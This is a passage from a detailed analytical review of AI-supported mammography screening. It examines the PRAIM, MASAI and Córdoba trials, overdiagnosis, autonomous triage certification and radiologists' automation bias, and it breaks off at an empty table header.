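A simpler calculation shows what each part of the adjustment does. Among exams without the normal tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 among controls. Equalising only the share of tagged exams in the two groups gives overall detection rates of 6.9 and 5.6 per 1,000, close to the published ones. The same step gives recall rates of 47 and 36 per 1,000, a much wider gap than in the raw data. The recall rates become nearly equal only when the analysis also accounts for who read the exams. Presumably the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most recalled more women anyway.

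The weights cannot correct for anything a radiologist noticed in the images before choosing a viewer. Among untagged exams, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% of controls, so the AI group may have had slightly more visible cancers to find. Differences between sites could also explain that gap. Eisemann and colleagues ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have shown no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the reported gain is still possible.

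The team also justified its choice of variables with a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. They added that analysis in the third round of journal revisions, according to the revision history in Eisemann and Baltus's *Code & supporting documents* (2024). The code and anonymised data are public, so others can try different adjustments.

Results from Denmark make a real gain in detection more plausible. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Randomised trials are better evidence for a firm estimate of the size of the effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, analyses three randomised or paired trials separately from weaker designs, and PRAIM is not among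 the three.

### What happened to the alerts

The safety net provides a more direct count of what the AI contributed, because the software recorded each alert and the radiologist's response.

| Step in the AI group | Exams | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 | |
| A radiologist called the exam normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
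| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Alerts led to the detection of one cancer for every 11 shown. After an accepted alert, 337 women had a false recall, or 1.7 for each cancer found through the alerts, compared with almost six per cancer across the whole AI group.

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is similar to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Some of them might have been found without the AI, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they "would have been missed otherwise". According to their description of the public dataset, an alert counts as accepted if any one reader accepted it. The other reader may already have flagged the same exam, which would then have gone to the conference without the AI. This could be common, since the average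 reader in Leibig and colleagues' study missed about 13% of the cancers that double reading found. The safety net therefore added at most 204 detected cancers, and possibly many fewer.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half, contrary to the assumption in the earlier simulation. Conferences then cleared about half of the exams for which a radiologist had accepted the alert. Some of the women they cleared may have had cancers that the AI had correctly located, as happened when arbitrators overruled Google's AI in London. Others were spared a needless recall. Only later diagnoses can show how many women were in each group.

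### Carcinoma in situ and overdiagnosis

Most of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the early form confined to the milk ducts. The adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 68% (95% confidence interval 30% to 117%). Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase of 8% that could be due to chance (−4% to 21%). DCIS made up 61 (30%) of the 204 safety-net cancers, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study. Leibig and colleagues' simulation had also shown a larger gain in sensitivity for in-situ cancers than for invasive ones.

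Some cases of DCIS would become invasive if left untreated, while others would never cause symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Detecting a cancer that would never cause symptoms is called overdiagnosis. It exposes a woman to surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without any benefit, and nobody can tell from her case alone that she was overdiagnosed.

Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups over time. If AI merely finds cancers earlier, the women screened with it should later have fewer interval cancers and fewer cancers at their next screening visit. If the later rates stay the same, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to clarify this. DCIS may require longer follow-up because it can remain confined to the ducts for many years.

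The results by tumour grade add to the doubt. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest. Radiologists found more grade 1 cancers in the AI group (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000) but fewer grade 3 cancers (0.6 against 0.8). Finding cancers earlier could reduce the number of grade 3 cancers at later visits, but it can hardly explain a lower number at the same visit. The lower number may be due to chance, given the many subgroup comparisons, or the weighting may not have made the groups fully comparable. PRAIM provides no evidence yet that AI found more of the cancers that most need early treatment.

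### Forty-five cancers among the exams tagged normal

The AI tagged 262,055 exams as normal across both groups. After reading them, radiologists sent 13,486 to a consensus conference, recalled 3,067 women and found 45 cancers. That is 1.7 cancers per 10,000 exams tagged as normal, compared with 142 per 10,000 untagged exams.

This is a strong result for the AI. The tagged exams contained only 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists found. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, the Mirai model dismissed a similar share (1.5%) when it cleared only 21% of exams. The sample is also large enough that chance matters little, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.3 cancers per 10,000. TRUST's certificate, by contrast, was weak because it rested on fewer than 1,000 dismissals.

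The rate of detection differed between the groups, however.

| Per 10,000 exams tagged normal | AI group (154,891 exams) | Control group (107,164 exams) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 519 | 509 |
| Recalls | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsies | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

One possible reason is that the tag made radiologists less attentive. They read tagged exams in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for exams on which the AI gave no opinion. Nobody measured reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tagged exams being easier. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may work partly by discouraging needless recalls through automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. Automation bias could also discourage radiologists from making necessary recalls.

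The conference rates are consistent with this. Radiologists in the AI group were more suspicious in general, sending 30% more of the untagged exams to conferences than the control group did, and the safety net can explain only a small part of that increase. Yet they flagged tagged exams only about as often as the control group did. They were therefore relatively less suspicious of tagged exams, and the tag is an obvious possible cause.

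Selection could produce the same pattern. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam might have switched to the usual software to examine it more closely, and filed the report there. If neither reader then filed from Vara's viewer, the exam and any cancer in it would count towards the control group. Eisemann and colleagues describe such switching for untagged exams, and only a handful of switches for tagged ones would be enough to affect the comparison. The control group also doesn't fully represent reading without AI, because some of its readers had probably seen the tag in the worklist before switching.

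The numbers are too small to settle the question. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of 16, the safety net may well have more than made up for it. The shortfall matters more because, if the tag did make the radiologists less attentive, alert radiologists would have found more than 20 cancers in the same exams.

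### If nobody had read the tagged exams

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had dismissed every tagged exam. They treated these exams in the AI group as normal, which removed any recalls and cancers among them, and left the control group unchanged. The AI group's adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's. Recalls were 15.0% lower and consensus conferences 19.4% lower.

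Detection hardly changed because the calculation removed only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group. The remaining advantage over the control group comes from how radiologists read the other exams, with the help of the safety net. Vara's *PRAIM*, a company post, says of this scenario that "even without a radiologist reviewing those, detection rates still improved", but in the actual study radiologists had reviewed all of those exams.

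The saving in work would be smaller than 56.7%, the share of exams that were tagged. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 seconds on an untagged one, so the tagged exams took up about 43% of their reading time. Holding fewer conferences would save some more time.

Still, by the values assumed earlier for Chow's rule, reading the tagged exams was a poor use of radiologists' time. That example counted two readers and their conference as one read, a false recall as 10 reads, and finding a cancer as worth 1,000 reads. Reading all 262,055 tagged exams and falsely recalling 3,022 women was equivalent to about 292,000 reads and found 45 cancers, or about 6,500 reads per cancer. In the control group alone, the figure was about 4,700. Reading the tagged exams would be worthwhile only to a programme that valued finding a cancer at several thousand reads.

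This reasoning has a gap because PRAIM counted a cancer only if screening found it. When the AI tagged an exam normal and both radiologists agreed, the study recorded the woman as healthy, even if she discovered a cancerous lump a year later. The figure of 1.7 per 10,000 therefore includes only the cancers that radiologists found among exams tagged normal, and the rate of cancers present must be higher.

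If screening detected about 70% of cancers, as it did in Germany between 2011 and 2016, roughly 1,200 women in PRAIM would have had an interval cancer. Many of these cancers would not have been visible at screening. Vara's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* summarises a study in which Byng and colleagues reviewed 2,396 German interval cancers. They classed 374 (16%) as overlooked by the readers and another 468 (20%) as showing minimal signs. Applied to PRAIM, the 16% rate suggests about 190 overlooked cancers. If the AI had tagged even a quarter of those exams normal, the cancers in them would outnumber the 45 that radiologists caught.

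Cancers that radiologists would miss anyway do not count against leaving exams unread, since reading would not have helped those women. But they would count if the tag caused the readers to miss them. They also add to the number of women with cancer who would get a normal letter based on the AI's result alone, which a programme should know before it adopts such a system.

Linking PRAIM to cancer registries would fill much of the gap. Eisemann and colleagues promised an analysis after two to three years, and the last women in the study passed the three-year mark in February 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. Outsiders cannot make this link because the public dataset has no identifiers and gives screening dates only to the nearest half-year. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without,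 HealthDay (2026) reports. This result is encouraging but concerns a different arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every exam.

A halfway option would also keep a radiologist involved. According to Inside Precision Medicine, Alexander Katalinic, a leader of the PRAIM study, thinks AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for exams tagged normal. Replacing one reader on those exams would save about 28% of all reads, and the remaining reader could still catch cancers like the 45.

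### A certificate for unread exams

In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE mark for "autonomous triage" in organised screening. A medical device needs this certificate to be sold in the European Union. The AI may now report exams that it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads every other exam. Vara describes its product as the first breast AI with such a certificate, and cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that PRAIM tested a different mode of use. MedTech Dive adds that Vara funded the study.

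The certificate permits this use but does not require programmes to adopt it. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes would not do so "tomorrow" and that the certificate should make more prospective research possible. A German guideline quoted by DocCheck is also tentative, stating only that AI has the potential to reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good.

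Vara attributes the approval largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's thresholds, tracks changes in X-ray equipment and daily performance, and returns a site to full reading by radiologists if the signals it monitors leave their permitted range. This should catch some failures quickly. For example, if a new X-ray machine made the AI classify 75% of exams as normal instead of 57%, the change would be obvious within days.

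A rise in missed cancers would be much harder to notice, because an unread exam leads to no recall and no biopsy. ATMON also tracks the cancer detection rate, but chance variation could hide a change at one site. An average PRAIM site screened about 23,000 women a year and found about 145 cancers. If the AI began to dismiss 5% of detectable cancers instead of 1.6%, the site would find about five fewer a year, while chance alone typically moves the annual count by about 12 in either direction. Pooling many sites would make such a change easier to detect if it affected all of them. For a fault at a single site, the first clear sign might be interval cancers, which take months or years to appear.

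## MASAI and the Córdoba trial: sorting exams by cancer risk

Risk triage, the more cautious design mentioned earlier, saves work without leaving any exam unread. The AI ranks exams by cancer risk, and the ranking only changes how many radiologists read each exam, regardless of how certain the AI is. An exam with an obvious tumour therefore gets the most attention, whereas under the Dutch rule based on uncertainty it needs no radiologist because the AI is sure about it.

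The main evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening. Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, were 12% less common, but chance could easily explain that difference. In a 2026 trial in Córdoba, Spain, AI went further and dismissed about two-thirds of exams, while radiologists also read the same exams in the usual way.

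### How MASAI sorted the exams

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each exam to AI-supported reading or standard double reading after a radiographer had taken the images. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara 1.7.0 scored each exam from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of exams at each score.

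- For scores 1 to 7, one radiologist read the exam, knowing its score.
- For scores 8 and 9, one radiologist read it, first without help and then with marks on suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions.
- For score 10, two radiologists read it, also with marks. If the exam was in the top 1%, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist made every decision, so the AI's coverage was zero. The interim results, for 39,996 women in the AI group, show how strongly cancers were concentrated among the exams with high scores. The table omits 306 exams that the software failed to score.

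| AI score | Readers | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 9 | One, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Only 7% of exams scored 10, instead of the intended 10%, but they contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found, so they are the obvious exams to give a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 more in an AI group of 53,000. If those extra cancers were spread across the scores like the ones in the table, using a single reader for exams scored 1 to 9 would miss three or four of them.

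The loss could be larger, because cancers that one radiologist misses tend to be subtle. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, Transpara 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. If the cancers that depend on a second reader are as hard to rank as interval cancers, triage would lose about 13 of the 23.

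Radiologists read about 5,100 exams with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, which is a reason to let AI dismiss such exams. However, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms that the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let AI dismiss low-scoring exams would need another way to deal with reported symptoms.

### Results for 105,915 women

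*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
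|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
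| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was single-blinded, so women and radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Blinding the women mattered because a woman who knew that AI had helped to clear her might be quicker or slower to see a doctor about a lump, which would affect the count of interval cancers. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of PRAIM, where radiologists chose which exams to read with AI. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the trial.

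The 44% saving in readings follows almost directly from the rules. Every exam in the AI group had one reading, the 3,800 exams with a score of 10 and the 368 without a score had a second, and each of the 2,023 consensus meetings counted as two. That adds up to about 61,260 readings, almost exactly the reported total. Nobody measured how much time radiologists saved.

Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, whereas most of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ. Hernström and colleagues regard the increase as earlier detection of cancers that matter, because most of the extra invasive ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. They found no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers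 were grade 1, the slowest-growing kind, so overdiagnosis remains possible. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

Adding the interval cancers gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time. If AI had only brought forward diagnoses that would have come within two years anyway, the totals would be about equal. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been diagnosed at the next screening visit, later, or never. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that Lång plans to study the next screening round, and the results should help to show which.

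The extra cancers also inflate sensitivity. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in each group, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the observed gain. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without, yet sensitivity for these cancers was slightly lower with AI (90.7% versus 91.8%). In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few are diagnosed between screening visits, and sensitivity is high however many of them radiologists miss.

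### The noninferiority margin

Lång and colleagues designed MASAI mainly to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to double reading, and secondarily whether it was better. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% above the control group's. The team chose this noninferiority margin by weighing interval cancers against workload. At the control group's rate, 20% is about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the margin implies that an increase of up to that size could be acceptable in return for nearly halving the number of readings.

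To show that AI-supported reading was noninferior, the trial had to rule out a true increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it met that standard. It did not establish superiority, which would require the whole interval to lie below 1. If AI made no difference to interval cancers, a gap at least as large as the observed one (82 versus 93) would still occur about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

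The trial only narrowly showed noninferiority. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21, and the trial would have failed its main test. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, a trial with this many would meet the margin only about a quarter of the time. Lång and colleagues had planned for a chance of at least 80%, so they presumably expected AI to lower the interval cancer rate.

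If AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need roughly 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of showing it. Randomised trials of 150,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States have yet to report results, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Much of the coverage treated the 12% as an established benefit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) stated that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an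 Impact in Reducing*, 2026).

The lower number of aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, is the most encouraging detail, because screening most needs to prevent these cancers. But Gommers and colleagues report tumour characteristics only descriptively, and chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

### Triage, marks and visible scores

Giving 92% of exams a single reader explains the saving in work, but not the extra cancers detected. On its own, it should have reduced the number detected by about 3 to 13. Apart from any contribution from chance, the gain must come from what the AI showed the radiologists.

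The marks are the obvious candidate, since they can point to a lesion that a reader has overlooked. But radiologists also saw the risk scores, which Lång and colleagues meant to bias them. Radiologists may look harder and recall more readily when they know that one in 14 exams in a worklist contains cancer, and may dismiss more harmless findings when they know that cancer is very unlikely. The instruction to recall women in the top 1% may have contributed too, although radiologists recalled only 39% of them.

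MASAI cannot separate these effects because the AI group got all of them together and the control group got none. To separate triage from marks, a trial would need at least two more groups, one with double reading plus marks and one with triage but no marks. Other studies offer only indirect evidence. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled results by how each programme used AI. Cancer detection was 2% higher with triage (95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 7% higher) and 31% higher with marks shown during ordinary reading (10% lower to 91% higher).

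That pattern slightly favours the marks. Only two studies tested marks alone, and both compared periods before and after AI was introduced. Apart from MASAI, the triage studies were simulations based on old readings, so they could not capture any change in how radiologists read. Most of these simulations also set their thresholds to keep detection about the same.

Radiologists' experience with the AI may also matter. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, which implies a gain of more than 50% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and trust it more, though the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

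The team is now looking for the cause and, Lång told Allegretto, will run the same AI on the control group's exams so that it can compare the two groups at each score. Two radiologists read the exams with a score of 10 in both groups, so any difference at that score would come from the marks, the visible score or the recall instruction, not the number of readers. Neither group had marks for scores of 1 to 7, so a difference there would reflect the missing second reader and the knowledge that the score was low. The effects of the marks and the visible score would still be hard to separate at a score of 10, where most of the cancers are.

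### Córdoba: AI dismissals alongside double reading

The Córdoba trial tested a step that MASAI had avoided, which was to clear low-risk exams without a radiologist. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues at the Reina Sofía University Hospital and the University of Córdoba applied two strategies to the exams of the same 31,301 women, screened between 2022 and 2024. One was standard double reading. In the other, Transpara 1.7 classed low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto summarises them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

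In Córdoba, the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. Those rates imply about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or roughly six false recalls for each extra cancer. In MASAI, 76 extra cancers came with only 7 extra false recalls. Still, about 13% of the recalled women in Córdoba had cancer with or without the AI strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

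Dismissing exams cannot find cancers, so the increase in detection must come from how radiologists read the remaining third, where they have AI support and cancers are more common. The increase also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%.

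The exams that the AI dismissed also went through standard double reading, which made the trial much safer for these women than real dismissal would have been. Because of this, the trial did not follow any women whose images no radiologist had seen.

### Missed cancers in randomised and paired trials

Córdoba used a paired design, which applies both strategies to every woman. Pairing removes the chance differences between groups, so a trial needs far fewer women. In Córdoba, a 16% rise in detection among 31,301 women had a p-value below 0.001, whereas a 20% rise among 80,020 women in MASAI's interim analysis had a p-value of 0.052.

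A paired trial can also identify which cancers one strategy found and the other missed. Judging dismissal requires this, because a net gain can hide losses. Córdoba's gain of about 31 cancers could mean that the AI strategy alone found 33 and double reading alone found 2, or 53 and 22 respectively. Both splits fit the reported p-value, but in the second, the AI strategy would have given a normal result to 22 women with detectable cancers. A randomised trial cannot make this comparison, because each woman's exam is read in only one way.

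Pairing also allows several strategies to share the same readings. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI judged each exam separately. This let the researchers compare two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, AI alone, and all three together (Dembrower and Strand, 2023).

But researchers learn little about interval cancers from paired trials. When one strategy misses a cancer but the other leads to a recall and a diagnosis, the woman is treated, so nobody learns when the cancer would otherwise have been found. Interval cancers in such a trial are mostly ones that both strategies missed, so researchers cannot use them to determine which strategy would lead to fewer. They also cannot tell from a paired trial whether the extra cancers were caught early or overdiagnosed. Even counting the cancers that both strategies missed takes time, and *Reducing decision errors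 in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes follow-up as an imperfect reference standard because researchers assume that women who develop no symptoms have no disease.

MASAI could compare interval cancers because each group was screened with only one strategy. Its weaknesses are that a difference of a few cancers can decide the outcome and that it did not test letting the AI dismiss exams. Running the AI on the control group's exams would help with the second weakness. Two radiologists read those exams without AI, and the team knows which of the women later had an interval cancer. The team could use the scores to count how many of the group's 262 screen-detected cancers and 93 interval cancers the AI would have dismissed at any given threshold.

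## How radiologists read the cases handed to them

The results for CoDoC and the Nijmegen rule assume that radiologists would read a deferred exam as they did years earlier, when they read every exam without AI. With deferral, cancer may become more common in the worklist, and radiologists know that an AI has already assessed each exam. Experiments show that either change can affect readers' decisions, but most of these experiments used far more extreme conditions than a screening programme would create.

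### When cancer becomes more common

Suppose 600 of 100,000 exams show cancer, and an AI dismisses 60,000 exams, including 10 with cancer. The 40,000 exams left for radiologists contain 590 cancers, so the cancer rate among the exams they read rises from 6 to about 15 per 1,000. The Nijmegen rule would avoid most of this increase because its AI also takes over many of the obvious cancers.

The change could matter because people often miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 exams with cancer and 50 without, under invented names, to the ordinary worklists of 14 radiologists. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 exams in a laboratory session,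 where half the exams showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital. One of the seven was a 10 mm area of pleomorphic calcifications, which radiologists are trained to treat as suspicious.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that a false alarm in the laboratory would not affect a patient. They raised false alarms on 27% of healthy exams in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although chance could explain that difference.

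Other research would predict more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not change consistently. Radiologists with a higher share of cancers in their worklist would therefore find more of them partly because they would recall more women, including more healthy ones.

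*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish experiment in which three radiologists read 758 old screening exams, half of them from women with cancer. The original readers had found 61% of the cancers and recalled 2% of the healthy women. The new readers found 81% and recalled 33%. In ordinary screening, that trade would mean about 260 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. Nobody had told the new readers how common cancer was in the set, but the team thinks they gradually noticed. They were also different people from the original readers and had no earlier images for comparison, which probably added to the false recalls.

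Neither experiment shows how a rise from 6 to 15 cancers per 1,000 would affect radiologists' reading. Evans and colleagues' test cases raised the cancer rate in the hospital's worklists by a similar proportion, from about 0.3% to 1%. They considered this unlikely to affect how radiologists read.

A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. Raising the chance of cancer from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, while raising it from 0.6% to 1.5% multiplies them by only 2.5. If readers' willingness to report cancer follows the logarithm of the odds, as an ideal observer's would, the smaller change would have about a fifth of the effect of the larger one, and a miss rate of 30% would fall to about 26%. If their willingness follows the plain difference in percentages, which is closer to the pattern Caruso and colleagues found, the miss rate would hardly change. Even under the first assumption,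 radiologists would find only about 15% of the cancers they used to miss, half the 30% that Bernstein and colleagues assumed in their hypothetical credit.

Readers would be justified in becoming somewhat more willing to recall women, because the shorter worklist contains only exams the AI did not dismiss, and that is weak evidence of cancer. The danger is that they shift too far or not at all.

### Following the AI's suggestion

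Automation bias can have a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group categorized correctly.

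| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI suggested the wrong BI-RADS category. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. These results compare readings with correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done without AI. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

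In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists read the same 758 exams again after six weeks, this time with a real AI product whose threshold suited ordinary screening. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women recalled fell from 33% to 14%. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed individual readings from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only 6 times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. The AI had in effect moved the radiologists back towards ordinary screening practice, in which fewer women are recalled, and this spared many healthy women a recall but missed some cancers that the radiologists had already noticed.

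Studies of other kinds of images also suggest that experience protects readers from AI mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless spot, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, but the share did not change for very experienced readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

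However, readers do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings of 220 women's mammograms, some by an AI and some by other radiologists. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made the first reading. Telling the second readers who had made the first reading raised their error correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

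Most of this benefit came from rejecting the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. They had also received a summary of the AI's common mistakes beforehand, whereas Dratsch and colleagues tried to make their system look reliable. Researchers from Hera-MI, which makes the AI, took part in the study.

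When an AI system defers an exam without showing its prediction, radiologists have nothing to follow. Showing the prediction brings back the risk that they will follow it when it is wrong. The AI is most often wrong on the exams it defers, so radiologists would see its predictions where they are least reliable.

### What to say about a deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The study asked 198 members of the public whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An AI had deferred all 80, and its predictions were right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The two accuracies in the first column of figures come directly from the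 paper, and the other two are approximations based on its pooled averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The AI tended to be wrong on photographs that people also found difficult, so people were less sure of their own judgment and easier to mislead.

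That mechanism could well apply to mammography, since the Nijmegen radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. The benefit of the note is less likely to carry over. Participants saw it on only half their photographs, so it singled those out as difficult. A radiologist whose worklist contains only deferred exams would see the same note every time and might soon ignore it. Animals were also present in about half the photographs, and the participants were not experts. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other images or more skilled readers.

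Announcing a deferral had a worse result in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. For each disease, the AI gave either a prediction or a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, and a few where it withheld a correct prediction.

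| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
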